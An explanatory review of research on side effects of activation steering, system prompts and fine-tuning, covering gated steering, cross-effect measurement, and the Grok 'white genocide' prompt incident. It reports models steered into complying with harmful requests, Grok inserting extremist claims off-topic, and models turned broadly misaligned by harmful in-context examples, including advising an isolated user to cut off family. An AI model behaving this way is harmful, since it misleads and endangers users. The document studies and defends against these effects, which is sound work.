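*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also chooses which dimensions of the activation to change. It leaves out dimensions whose values barely differ between toxic and non-toxic text. At each step, it steers a remaining dimension only if that dimension's current value is more typical of toxic text. Suppose a dimension averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with equal spread. *GAPS* would steer that dimension at a value of 1.4, which is closer to the toxic average, but not at 0.3.

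They tested whether this reduced toxic continuations of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. They also measured the effect on unrelated text, using the probability the model gave to the right answers on MMLU and its perplexity on Wikipedia sentences. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. The results are for Gemma-3 4B.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Probability of right answer | Wikipedia perplexity |
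|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 0.586 | 16.06 |
| Conditional steering | 3.70% | 0.570 | 15.88 |
| Conditional steering with GAPS | 2.14% | 0.569 | 15.70 |
| Dynamically scaled steering | 3.52% | 0.573 | 15.76 |

Adding GAPS to dynamically scaled steering lowered toxicity to 0.48 percent within the same limit on lost capability. For a given level of toxicity, the two gated methods also raised Wikipedia perplexity less than steering every token did. But a perfect gate would leave the last two columns unchanged. All three steered versions lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.013 to 0.017, so some steering was still reaching exam questions unrelated to toxicity.

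The extra selectivity helped less in other cases. When Fereidouni and colleagues steered Qwen-3 1.7B away from single concepts such as "baby" or "church", conditional steering reduced mentions to 66.8 percent of their original level, and GAPS reduced them to 61.4 percent.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested token-by-token gates on larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They gave the models system prompts telling them to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. One of their methods measures each token's position along the honesty direction and reflects dishonest tokens across a boundary. If the boundary is at 2, a token at −1 moves to 5, a token at 1.9 moves to 2.1, and a token at 3 doesn't move.

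This method and uniform steering both restored much of the wanted behavior, but uniform steering lowered scores the most on three tests of general ability. It also made the models repeat themselves much more in long conversations. The reflection method preserved general ability best, probably because it makes large changes only to the tokens furthest from honest.

These token-level gates are less suited to the company's problem because they detect whether text already has the wanted trait. That works for honesty, which a developer wants everywhere, but a similar gate for terseness would also shorten a long soup recipe. To confine a trait to legal questions, the gate has to respond to the subject of the request, as Lee and colleagues' condition vector does.

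Other methods adapt the change itself to the input. *IDEEA* (2026) sorts example activations into clusters and can choose a steering direction based on the cluster nearest the current input. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected dimensions instead of adding a constant to them. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the recipe's bridge value of 0 would leave it at 0. Real activations are rarely exactly zero, so the recipe would get a smaller push rather than none.

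### Steering for a single token

Developers can also limit how long steering lasts. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (October 2026), Zhu and Zhu tested what they call Prefix Steering, which begins at the last token of the prompt and stops after a set number of tokens, sometimes just one. The model then writes the rest of its answer without steering.

The researchers used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks were to make answers safe, positive or polite. In the other two, the model had to solve a math problem and state its answer in a particular format. They measured general capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks and on the math problems for the other two.

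For each method, they tried nine layers and several steering strengths on 50 tuning examples. They kept the combination that gave the most control over the behavior while preserving at least 80 percent of the unsteered model's capability score. They then compared steering for one token, for five tokens and for the whole answer.

Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control of steering throughout, and generally preserved more capability. Steering five tokens tended to give stronger control than steering one, but preserved somewhat less capability. Steering throughout still gave the strongest control in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, the researchers also tried steering strengths that faded gradually or adapted to the text. These sometimes gave more control than steering only the first few tokens, but they did not consistently do better on both control and capability.

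Brief steering can have a lasting effect because each new token depends on the earlier ones. In one example, steering the last prompt token of a request for drug synthesis instructions made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse. The opening word may have led to the rest of the refusal, or later tokens may have drawn on the altered activation through attention. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The math tasks suggest that the effect isn't limited to the opening words, since the required format appears only after the reasoning.

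Zhu and Zhu also derive how much stronger a single push must be to have the same effect on one attention head as a weaker push at many positions:

single strength = repeated strength × (attention to all steered tokens / attention to the single token)

If the repeated strength is 0.1 and the single token receives a fifth of the attention paid to all the steered tokens, the matching strength is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The formula assumes that activations otherwise stay fixed, but they change as the model writes. A single push with exactly the same effect as steering throughout might also reduce capability by the same amount, so the advantage of a short prefix must come partly from its differences from steering throughout.

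The comparison may somewhat favor short prefixes. For the standard method of adding a vector, the researchers tried only four strengths, each 10 times the last. If steering throughout works best at a strength between two of these, they would have missed it.

Prefix Steering still acts on every request, including irrelevant ones. Steering toward the Golden Gate Bridge at a single token could leave math scores intact and still put the bridge into a recipe. A gate that limits steering to relevant requests would address this. The two methods should combine easily, because Lee and colleagues' gate decides while the model processes the prompt, and Prefix Steering begins at the prompt's last token. On requests that pass the gate, steering at even one token could still change unintended traits.

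## Steering one behavior and measuring 66 others

Gates and short prefixes limit where and for how long steering acts, but a developer still needs to know which other traits it changes. Ong and colleagues measured these changes in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B for 67 behaviors, including empathy, humor, code documentation and refusal. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behavior, steered the models with it, and used an LLM judge to score every answer on all 67 behaviors.

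The results form a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. A behavior got a row in the analysis only if its vector reliably changed it in the intended direction. In each Gemma model 52 vectors did this, and in Qwen 47 did. The remaining behaviors still had columns, because steering another behavior could change them.

### Computing one entry

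Suppose the steered behavior is terseness and the measured one is empathy. The researchers first find the widest range of strengths that leaves the text intact, say from −0.02 to 0.02. They then steer at five evenly spaced strengths and sample four answers at each, so each of the 96 prompts yields 20 answers. For one prompt, an angry complaint, the average empathy scores might look like this (all numbers in this example are invented):

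| Steering strength | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy score | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The next step is to fit a straight line through these points. Because the five strengths average to zero, its slope is:

slope = Σ(strength × score) / Σ(strength²) = −0.010 / 0.001 = −10

If a coding request has a slope of −2, the average over the two prompts is −6. Multiplying by the width of the range gives the size of the side effect:

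−6 × 0.04 = −0.24

Steering across the full range therefore lowers empathy by about a quarter of a point on the judge's four-point scale. A developer who starts at zero and steers only toward terseness would see about half that drop. Multiplying by the width of the range makes vectors comparable within a model, since some vectors damage the text at much lower strengths than others.

The real calculation averages 96 slopes. Ong and colleagues test whether that average differs from zero, given how much the slopes vary, and count the effect as significant if the result holds after correcting for the thousands of pairs tested.

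### How common the side effects are

Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of steered and measured behaviors showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, as noted in the first section, but the strongest tenth exceeded 0.75 points in the two larger models. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative, the habit of offering unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors in that model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only nine.

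Random directions still had almost no effect at 7.5 times the usual strength, though the researchers tested this in only six cases and with one random seed. They also computed the matrix separately from two halves of the prompts, and at least 99 of the 100 largest effects had the same sign in both halves.

Some of the 67 behaviors overlap in meaning, which could inflate the count of significant effects. For example, a model that gives minimal answers can hardly show much initiative. But pairs of behaviors that almost never occur together in ordinary answers made up 12 to 17 percent of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs. Similarity between the behaviors' written definitions also predicted the effects poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.10.

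The judge is a more serious weakness. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the main behaviors by correcting drafts from a language model, without seeing the judge's scores. The researcher's ratings and the judge's met the team's standard of agreement, a rank correlation of at least 0.70, for only four of the 15 behaviors. They agreed almost perfectly on empathy and harmful intent, but the lowest correlation was 0.30. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the result for any single pair of behaviors.

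### From terse to elaborate

A single pattern accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in the matrix. At one end, the model volunteers suggestions, gives examples and explains background, and at the other it gives short, punchy answers. Many vectors push the model toward one end or the other, whatever behavior they target.

Along such an axis, a side effect is roughly how far the vector pushes the model toward elaboration multiplied by how strongly the measured behavior responds. If a vector pushes by −0.9, it lowers a behavior with a response of 1.0 by 0.9 points and one with a response of 0.2 by 0.18 points (again, invented numbers). The company's terseness vector would probably have similar effects. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points and initiative by 0.90.

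The axis could come from how the judge scores long answers instead of from a change in the model. Ong and colleagues tested this by removing the usual relation between length and score and rebuilding the matrix. The axis still accounted for 71 to 76 percent of the variance. In unsteered answers, the leading pattern accounted for only 9 to 10 percent, so the judge and the choice of behaviors alone are unlikely to have created the axis.

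The length and elaboration axis explains the large effects better than it explains each individual effect. For about half of the significant effects, most of the change came from something else, as did most of the effect on safety behaviors such as refusal in the Gemma models. A developer who corrected only for length and elaboration would still miss many side effects.

### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

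A common shortcut is to compare two steering vectors, usually by cosine similarity, and assume that similar ones have similar effects. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, so it implies that steering toward thoroughness affects uncertainty disclosure in the same way that steering toward uncertainty disclosure affects thoroughness. In Gemma-3-4B, however, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs, and most of these pairs held up in a stricter test.

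A symmetric measure gets at least one direction wrong in each such pair. This limits its accuracy on the signs of mutual effects to between 87 and 91 percent, which would still be useful. But it was much worse at predicting the effects as a whole. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variance in effects it had not been fitted to, and the best of several refined versions explained 23 percent.

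### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' alternative treats the steered and measured behaviors differently. It has two parts, both trained on between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model. A probe for each behavior, r, learns to predict the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. A linear map, W, learns how activations at the steering layer relate to activations at that later layer. The forecast for steering with vector v is:

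forecast = (Wv) · r

The map estimates what the steering vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe estimates how that change will affect the behavior's score.

A two-dimensional example shows how this allows opposite signs. To keep it simple, assume that W leaves vectors unchanged.

| Behavior | Steering vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Uncertainty disclosure | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

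Steering toward thoroughness changes uncertainty disclosure by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = +0.5, but steering toward uncertainty disclosure changes thoroughness by (0, 1) · (1, −0.5) = −0.5. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is zero, so it doesn't predict whether either effect is positive or negative.

To test the method, the researchers hid all measurements for one behavior at a time and forecast them. Among the tenth of forecasts with the largest predicted size, 68 to 78 percent had the correct direction. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50 to 58 percent.

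Cosine similarity, however, got the direction right in 66 to 75 percent of its own top tenth, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance. The new method's advantage is clearer when it ranks all the effects of a new vector. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. These figures include only behaviors that the probes could recognize reliably, and the new method's correlations fell to 0.22 to 0.30 when the test included all 67 behaviors. The new method also covers behaviors that have no working steering vector.

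The forecast predicts the size of effects poorly. Some behaviors respond to almost any steering, so ranking behaviors by how much they moved under other vectors identifies the largest effects more often. Of the top five behaviors in that ranking, 42 to 54 percent had effects among the largest tenth, compared with 25 to 34 percent of the forecast's top five. The ranking requires measurements from earlier steering, but a developer who has them could use it to choose which behaviors to test and use the forecast to guess which way each will move.

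### Steering that weakens refusals

Weaker refusal is the side effect that most obviously reduces safety. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering models toward harmless goals, even formatting answers as JSON, made them more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Side effects can be large even when the intended change is small. *STR* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) steered three models toward corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. In Gemma-3-4B, the average probability of the corrigible answer on multiple-choice questions rose from 77.1 to 80.3 percent, while compliance with harmful requests rose from 11.4 to 45.9 percent. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi et al., 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B toward the same trait and found that compliance with harmful requests rose from 28.7 to 45.0 percent.

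One possible repair is to remove the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction, as concept ablation does with activations. The repaired vector has zero cosine similarity with the refusal direction, but refusals can still change. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that the repair did not fully restore the original model's safety. It also found that steering made models refuse more harmless requests, so steering does not always simply make models more compliant. In Aravindan and colleagues' tests, the repair left Qwen less safe than before steering and weakened the intended effect in Llama.

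These results are consistent with the cross-effect matrix. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal vector and its measured effect on refusal, so low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe to use.

### Choosing a cleaner vector

Several methods try to prevent side effects by changing the vector or the part of the model that receives it. An early one, from *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024), uses a sparse autoencoder to measure how steering changes the model's text. The paper begins by showing that the text a feature produces when added to the activations can differ from the text it is active on. One feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", but adding it made the model write the digits of years, which usually come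 next, instead of writing about months.

Their method, SAE-targeted steering, chooses a vector by its measured effects:

1. Steer the model with each of 50,000 vectors and collect its text.
2. Run the text back through the unsteered model and record how much each feature's average activity has changed.
3. Fit a linear map that predicts these changes from the vector.
4. Use the map to build the vector that most increases the wanted feature, then subtract a correction for changes that steering tends to cause whichever vector is used.

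The method limits changes in other features mostly through how the researchers set the strengths in step 1; the last two steps don't explicitly penalize such changes. The researchers adjusted each vector's strength until it worsened the model's predictions of text by the same fixed amount. Suppose two vectors each raise a wedding feature by 1 point per unit of strength, but one disrupts so much else that it reaches that amount at a strength of 2, while the other reaches it at 10. The recorded increases are then 2 and 10 points, so the fitted map favors the vector that disrupts less.

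Chalnev and colleagues tested the method on nine targets, such as weddings, London and anger. Their measure was a score for the target multiplied by a score for coherence. In Gemma-2-2B, the method averaged 0.36, compared with 0.22 for difference-of-means vectors, and scored higher on seven of the nine targets. In the 9-billion-parameter version, it averaged 0.34, compared with 0.25, but difference-of-means vectors scored higher on four targets.

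The method preserves coherence, but not necessarily other traits. At a very high strength, the London vector made the model write about little except fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. The researchers tested only base models and did not measure refusals. A developer doesn't have to name the traits to protect, but needs a sparse autoencoder with a feature for the target. The larger model's autoencoder had no feature for London alone, so the researchers combined three related features.

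### Naming the trait to protect

OPIUM, Aravindan and colleagues' method, protects a trait that the developer names in advance. It starts with an existing vector v₀ and searches for a new vector v that minimizes:

loss = ‖z(v) − z(v₀)‖² on useful prompts + λ · ‖z(v) − z(0)‖² on harmful prompts

Here z is the activation at a later layer on the last token of the prompt, and λ sets the weight of the protection. The first term pushes the result toward that of ordinary steering when steering is useful, and the second pushes it toward that of no steering when a request is harmful. The new vector must have the same length as the old one, so the search can't succeed just by shrinking the vector.

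One vector can partly satisfy both terms because later layers respond to it differently depending on the prompt, so the software doesn't need a gate to recognize harmful requests. The search used 32 prompts of each kind and took minutes, but a developer must repeat it for every new vector.

The results depend on which later layer the search compares. Steering Qwen toward corrigibility raised its compliance with harmful requests from 28.7 to 45.0 percent. With the search, compliance fell to between 26.6 and 34.1 percent, so some choices of layer removed the side effect and others left part of it. Aravindan and colleagues have no principled way to choose the layer.

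They also reversed the two goals to improve a refusal vector that had made models turn down harmless requests. In this table, higher is better in the middle column and lower is better in the right column.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Full answers to harmless requests | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Refusal vector after OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |

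OPIUM restored the helpful answers but lost almost three-quarters of the safety improvement. The method can also fail when the wanted and protected behaviors are hard to separate. If a developer steers a model to answer in French, its refusals should be in French too, but the second term of the loss pulls them back toward the original model's English.

### Replacing part of the model

Yu and colleagues introduced supervised transcoder replacement (STR) in September 2026. It changes the part of the model that receives the vector. A transcoder is a network that imitates one of the model's internal computations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers replace one such computation with a transcoder and train it, together with a temporary steering vector, toward three goals:

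- Under steering, the model should show the target behavior.
- Under the same steering, its answers to harmful requests should stay close to the original model's.
- Without steering, all its outputs should stay close to the original's.

They then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector, and build an ordinary steering vector from the transcoder's features. The developer needs examples of the target behavior, examples of the behavior to protect, and general text before training starts, but the approach can help steering methods that have no protection of their own.

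The table shows how often each model complied with 1,073 harmful requests from three datasets not used in training. All the vectors steer toward corrigibility.

| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering | OPIUM | Ordinary steering with STR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4% | 45.9% | 38.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 25.8% | 17.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9% | 32.8% | 26.3% | 12.3% |

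STR removed most or all of the added compliance in every model, while OPIUM did so only in Llama. Yu and colleagues ran OPIUM with their own settings. Its results are sensitive to the comparison layer, so a different layer might have worked better in the Gemma models.

Part of STR's advantage may come from weaker steering. The researchers compare the target effect with the original unsteered model, but the replacement alone already made the models favor corrigible answers more. Against its own unsteered baseline, each replacement model gained less from the steering vector than the original did:

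| Model | Gain from steering the original | Gain from steering with STR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.3 points | 5.9 points |

Yu and colleagues used the same nominal steering strength throughout. Raising it in the replacement models until the gains in the target behavior matched would show how much of the protection remains.

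The tests also cover only one target behavior and one protected behavior. The second training goal keeps the model close to the original on harmful requests, but nothing in the training protects empathy toward an upset user while steering is on. Steering a replacement model on Ong and colleagues' six prompt sets and scoring all 67 behaviors would show whether the other side effects also shrink or only the protected trait improves.

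## Grok and South Africa: a system prompt off topic

A system prompt, like a steering vector, applies to every request. On May 14, 2025, an altered system prompt made Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations.

Users of the social network X can mention Grok in a post and get a public reply. That Wednesday, Grok kept writing about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'* (2025), an Associated Press report, says most of the questions had nothing to do with the country. Users had asked about video games, baseball and the return of the HBO name. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" Grok replied that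 the claim of white genocide was highly controversial.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes a Wired report that Grok often seemed to start on topic and then changed the subject. The off-topic replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

### What xAI confirmed

xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, in a statement that VentureBeat quotes at length. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated the company's policies, and it had bypassed the usual code review. xAI reversed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

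The company also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software, where the public could comment on every change. It said it would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. These measures control who can change the prompt and how soon someone notices a mistake. In its statement, the company didn't mention testing new prompts on unrelated posts before release, which would probably have revealed this problem immediately.

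xAI did not say who made the change or publish its wording, so outside accounts of the wording are inferences. Golbeck noticed that Grok's replies made nearly identical points, although chatbot answers usually vary. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake that brought it up too often. Platformer takes xAI's statement as confirmation that someone had told Grok to take the "white genocide" narrative seriously. Grok itself gave one user what it presented as the text of the change, but a model can invent such a text as well as repeat it.

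The phrase "on a political topic" leaves unclear whether the instruction limited when Grok should give the response. It may have set no condition, so that Grok applied it to every post, or it may have set one that Grok didn't follow. The replies to posts about dogs and baseball make the first more likely, but nobody outside xAI can check.

It is also unclear whether the change affected more than one subject. Grok questioned the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust at about the same time, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether this was connected to the change. If it was, an instruction about one subject changed how Grok treated historical evidence on another. Another possible cause is the prompt that xAI published on Thursday, which included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Neither instruction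 was limited to a particular subject.

A second episode, in July 2025, is a clearer case of changed traits. Gizmodo's *The Day Grok Tried to Be Human* reports that Grok praised Hitler and repeated extremist talking points for 16 hours, and that xAI attributed this to Grok trying to sound too human. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from the prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still only predicting the next word.

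### When an instruction applies

The probability of each token depends on the weights and on all the text before it:

P(next token | system prompt, conversation; weights)

An edited system prompt can shift a model's output probabilities no matter what the user asks. If the company restores the old prompt, the probabilities in a new conversation return to exactly what they were before the edit.

Suppose a museum wants its chatbot to tell visitors that it closes on Mondays. The table compares two ways to write the instruction.

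| Visitor's question | "Mention that we close on Mondays." | "If a visitor asks about opening times, mention that we close on Mondays." |
|---|---|---|
| Are you open on Monday? | applies | applies |
| When is it quietest? | applies | unclear |
| Who painted the portrait in room 4? | applies, if read literally | does not apply |

With the first wording, a model may still leave Mondays out of its answer about the portrait, but only by inferring what the museum meant. The second wording gives the model a test to apply to the question. OpenAI's instruction against mentioning goblins works the same way, because it allows creatures that are clearly relevant.

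Models carry out simple tests well. *Test, then Route* (2026) gave a model a rule to flag orders whose total exceeded a limit and approve the rest. The model was right on 98.4 percent of 228 screened items. The study traces the test to layer 20 and places the start of the next stage between layers 22 and 23, so the model seems to determine whether the condition holds before it chooses an action.

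Comparing two numbers is easier than judging whether a text is relevant. In *MisleadQA* (2026), models judged whether a passage applied to the case in a question, regardless of whether the passage was true. They recognized 96 to 100 percent of the passages that did apply. When the passage covered a different case, they called it "not applicable" only 62 percent of the time, even though it stated its scope explicitly. Some of the other answers were "cannot determine", and the passages contained facts rather than instructions, so the result doesn't give an error rate for system prompts. It does suggest that models sometimes apply a text to cases outside its stated scope. As with the gates for steering vectors, even a low error rate can produce many mistakes when few requests meet the condition.

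Assistants that store facts about their users have the same problem, because those facts enter the context even when they are irrelevant to the question. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this with questions unrelated to the user's stored preferences, and counts any personal reference as a fault. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) asks models to choose whether a stored preference should be ignored, support the task or dominate it. According to *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), that work found that irrelevant memories can interfere with a model's understanding of what the user wants. An irrelevant memory can therefore make an answer worse even if the answer never mentions it.

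### Harmful examples in the context

Grok's altered prompt contained an instruction to give a particular response, but examples alone can also have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues reported that putting harmful examples from a narrow domain in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned without any training. They attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that the effect was stronger when the model was told to prioritize the context.

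Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested which features of the context matter. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports before a question and sampled answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They presented the advice either as a series of prompts and responses, ending with a space for the model's response, or as documents to consult. They used ten separate sets of examples for each subject and 64 questions, and an LLM judge applied Betley and colleagues' cut-offs.

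When the finance advice appeared as earlier responses, 30.6 percent of Gemini's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6 percent when the same advice appeared as documents. For sports advice, the rates were 32.3 and 0.8 percent. The difference remained when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. When asked about feeling isolated after a move abroad, the model shown reckless earlier responses advised cutting off all communication with friends and family back home.

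A further experiment presented one set of financial advice in several ways:

| Presentation of the eight harmful answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Prompts and responses, with an open space at the end | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Documents, plus a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
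| Log, plus a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |

Harmful text had little effect unless the prompt presented it as behavior to continue. The request to continue did not cause misalignment by itself, since Gemini gave no misaligned answers when the documents contained safe advice.

The two rows with the highest rates are weaker evidence of spillover because their prompt included an instruction to keep the style, attitude and decision rule of the examples. The instruction named no subject, so reckless answers about other things partly followed it. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction following would predict this result. The first row is better evidence because its prompt had no instruction to carry the recklessness over to other subjects.

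More examples did not make the effect stronger. With financial advice, Gemini's rate of misaligned answers was about 40 percent with two to eight examples and 7.8 percent with 64, as refusals became more common. The longer prompts extended a single set of examples, so their content or length may also have mattered. How much misalignment a dataset causes in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it causes in a prompt. Medical advice, which reliably causes emergent misalignment in fine-tuning, produced 4.7 percent misaligned answers in a test where financial advice produced 40 percent.

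The effect also varied greatly between models. Examples of financial advice made 10.9 percent of Grok 4.1's answers misaligned and 1.6 percent of Kimi K2.5's. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, though with 32 answers per condition the test could have missed a low rate. Presenting the advice as responses had no consistent effect on several open Qwen and Mistral models, even with up to 128 examples. A prompt that is safe with one model may therefore be unsafe with another.

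Where a text appears in the context can also affect how a model responds to it. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers either in the model's own earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, and asked the model to continue the pattern. Gemini gave misaligned answers 45 to 52 percent of the time across both placements. Grok gave them 35 percent of the time for finance and 19 percent for sports when the harmful answers were in its own earlier turns, but no more than 2 percent of the time when they were in tool output.

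A system prompt can limit spillover as well as cause it. When the user's message contained the harmful examples and a request to continue them, between 40 and 56 percent of Gemini's answers were misaligned. Adding a system message that described the examples as untrusted evidence reduced that share to zero in all four versions of the test, with 105 answers in each. The messages were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show that the defense would work against an attack rewritten to get around it.

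### What deleting the prompt undoes

Editing a system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so xAI could stop the South Africa replies by restoring the earlier text. xAI also traced the change to the prompt of a single product, the response bot on X, so the same model should have behaved as before wherever it ran under a different prompt.

While a system prompt is in place, it can affect as wide a range of topics and traits as a change to the weights. Grok brought up South Africa in replies on unrelated topics, and the system prompts that asked for warmth sometimes also made models less accurate.

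The replies a model wrote under a prompt also remain after the prompt is deleted. If a conversation continues, the model reads them along with each new question. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this usually matters little. When the models' own earlier turns contained eight harmful answers and the user didn't ask for more, Gemini gave misaligned answers 1.0 to 4.8 percent of the time, and Grok gave none. The risk is greater if a company later trains on replies written under the prompt, as OpenAI did with answers that mentioned goblins, because the behavior can then persist after the prompt is gone.

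## One test suite for steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Steering, prompting and fine-tuning can all cause spillover, but most studies test only one of them or compare two on a single trait, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with warmth. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a comparison of 23 methods on the same models, targets and tests. Nineteen methods use steering, two use prompting, and two use fine-tuning (one trains a LoRA adapter and the other trains all the weights).

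### Eleven side effects in one number

The researchers used two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models from Google, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In each test, they wanted a particular concept to appear in the model's answers. They took 500 concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and had another model write 72 pairs of answers for each concept. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, but only one includes the concept.

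To measure the target effect, GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly the concept appeared in answers to general instructions, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clear). A concept that turns up in an answer about something else counts as a success, so the suite doesn't measure spillover onto other inputs. By its standard, the Golden Gate Bridge belongs in the pretzel recipe. The suite measures what else changes, in eleven ways:

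- two ratings of the text by GPT-4o-mini, for fluency and for relevance to the instruction
- four tests of ability: MMLU (general knowledge), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (math problems) and IFEval (following instructions that software can check)
- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones
- TruthfulQA, and two measures of social bias, one for questions that give enough information to answer and one for questions that don't

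Yang and colleagues average the eleven results with equal weight:

combined side effect = (1/11) · Σ (worsening on a measure / length of its scale)

For example, if relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, the worsening is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, which adds about 0.018 to the combined figure. An improvement counts as negative, so it can cancel a loss elsewhere.

Five of the measures (MMLU, SuperGLUE, TruthfulQA and the two for bias) use only the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answer options, so they can't detect damage that appears only when the model writes at length. The suite also leaves out most aspects of the model's manner, such as the empathy and humor that Ong and colleagues include in their cross-effect matrix.

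### The prompt that no steering method beat

The stronger of the two prompting baselines uses a separate prompt for each concept, written by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. On both Gemma models, any steering method that had a larger target effect than these prompts also had a larger combined side effect.

The best steering method, A-PSR, learns to imitate what such a prompt does. It acts at every layer and varies its strength from token to token. At its selected strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. Its combined side effects were 0.11 and 0.12 respectively, an average loss of 11 to 12 percent of each scale.

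A separate test on 50 concepts gives more detail about the baselines. The table shows how scores on the two-point scales changed from the original model, first for the 2-billion-parameter model and then for the 9-billion one. The fixed prompt is one sentence telling the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. Full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, so its figures come from only 13 and 15 concepts.

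| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 / 1.08 | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 / 1.45 | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.02 / −0.03 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 / 0.82 | 0.30 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.53 | 0.10 / 0.21 |
| A-PSR steering | 1.31 / 1.41 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| Difference-of-means steering | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.26 / 0.14 |

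On the larger model, the tailored prompt had a stronger target effect than either kind of fine-tuning and did less damage. On the smaller model, fine-tuning had a stronger effect than the tailored prompt but reduced relevance about three to six times as much. The fixed prompt had the strongest target effect of all 23 methods on the larger model, but it reduced relevance more than ten times as much as the tailored prompt did.

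These figures are for English, and the damage was often greater in other languages. On the larger model, the LoRA adapter's loss of relevance rose from 0.19 in English to an average of 0.51 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The tailored prompt's loss rose only from 0.04 to 0.08.

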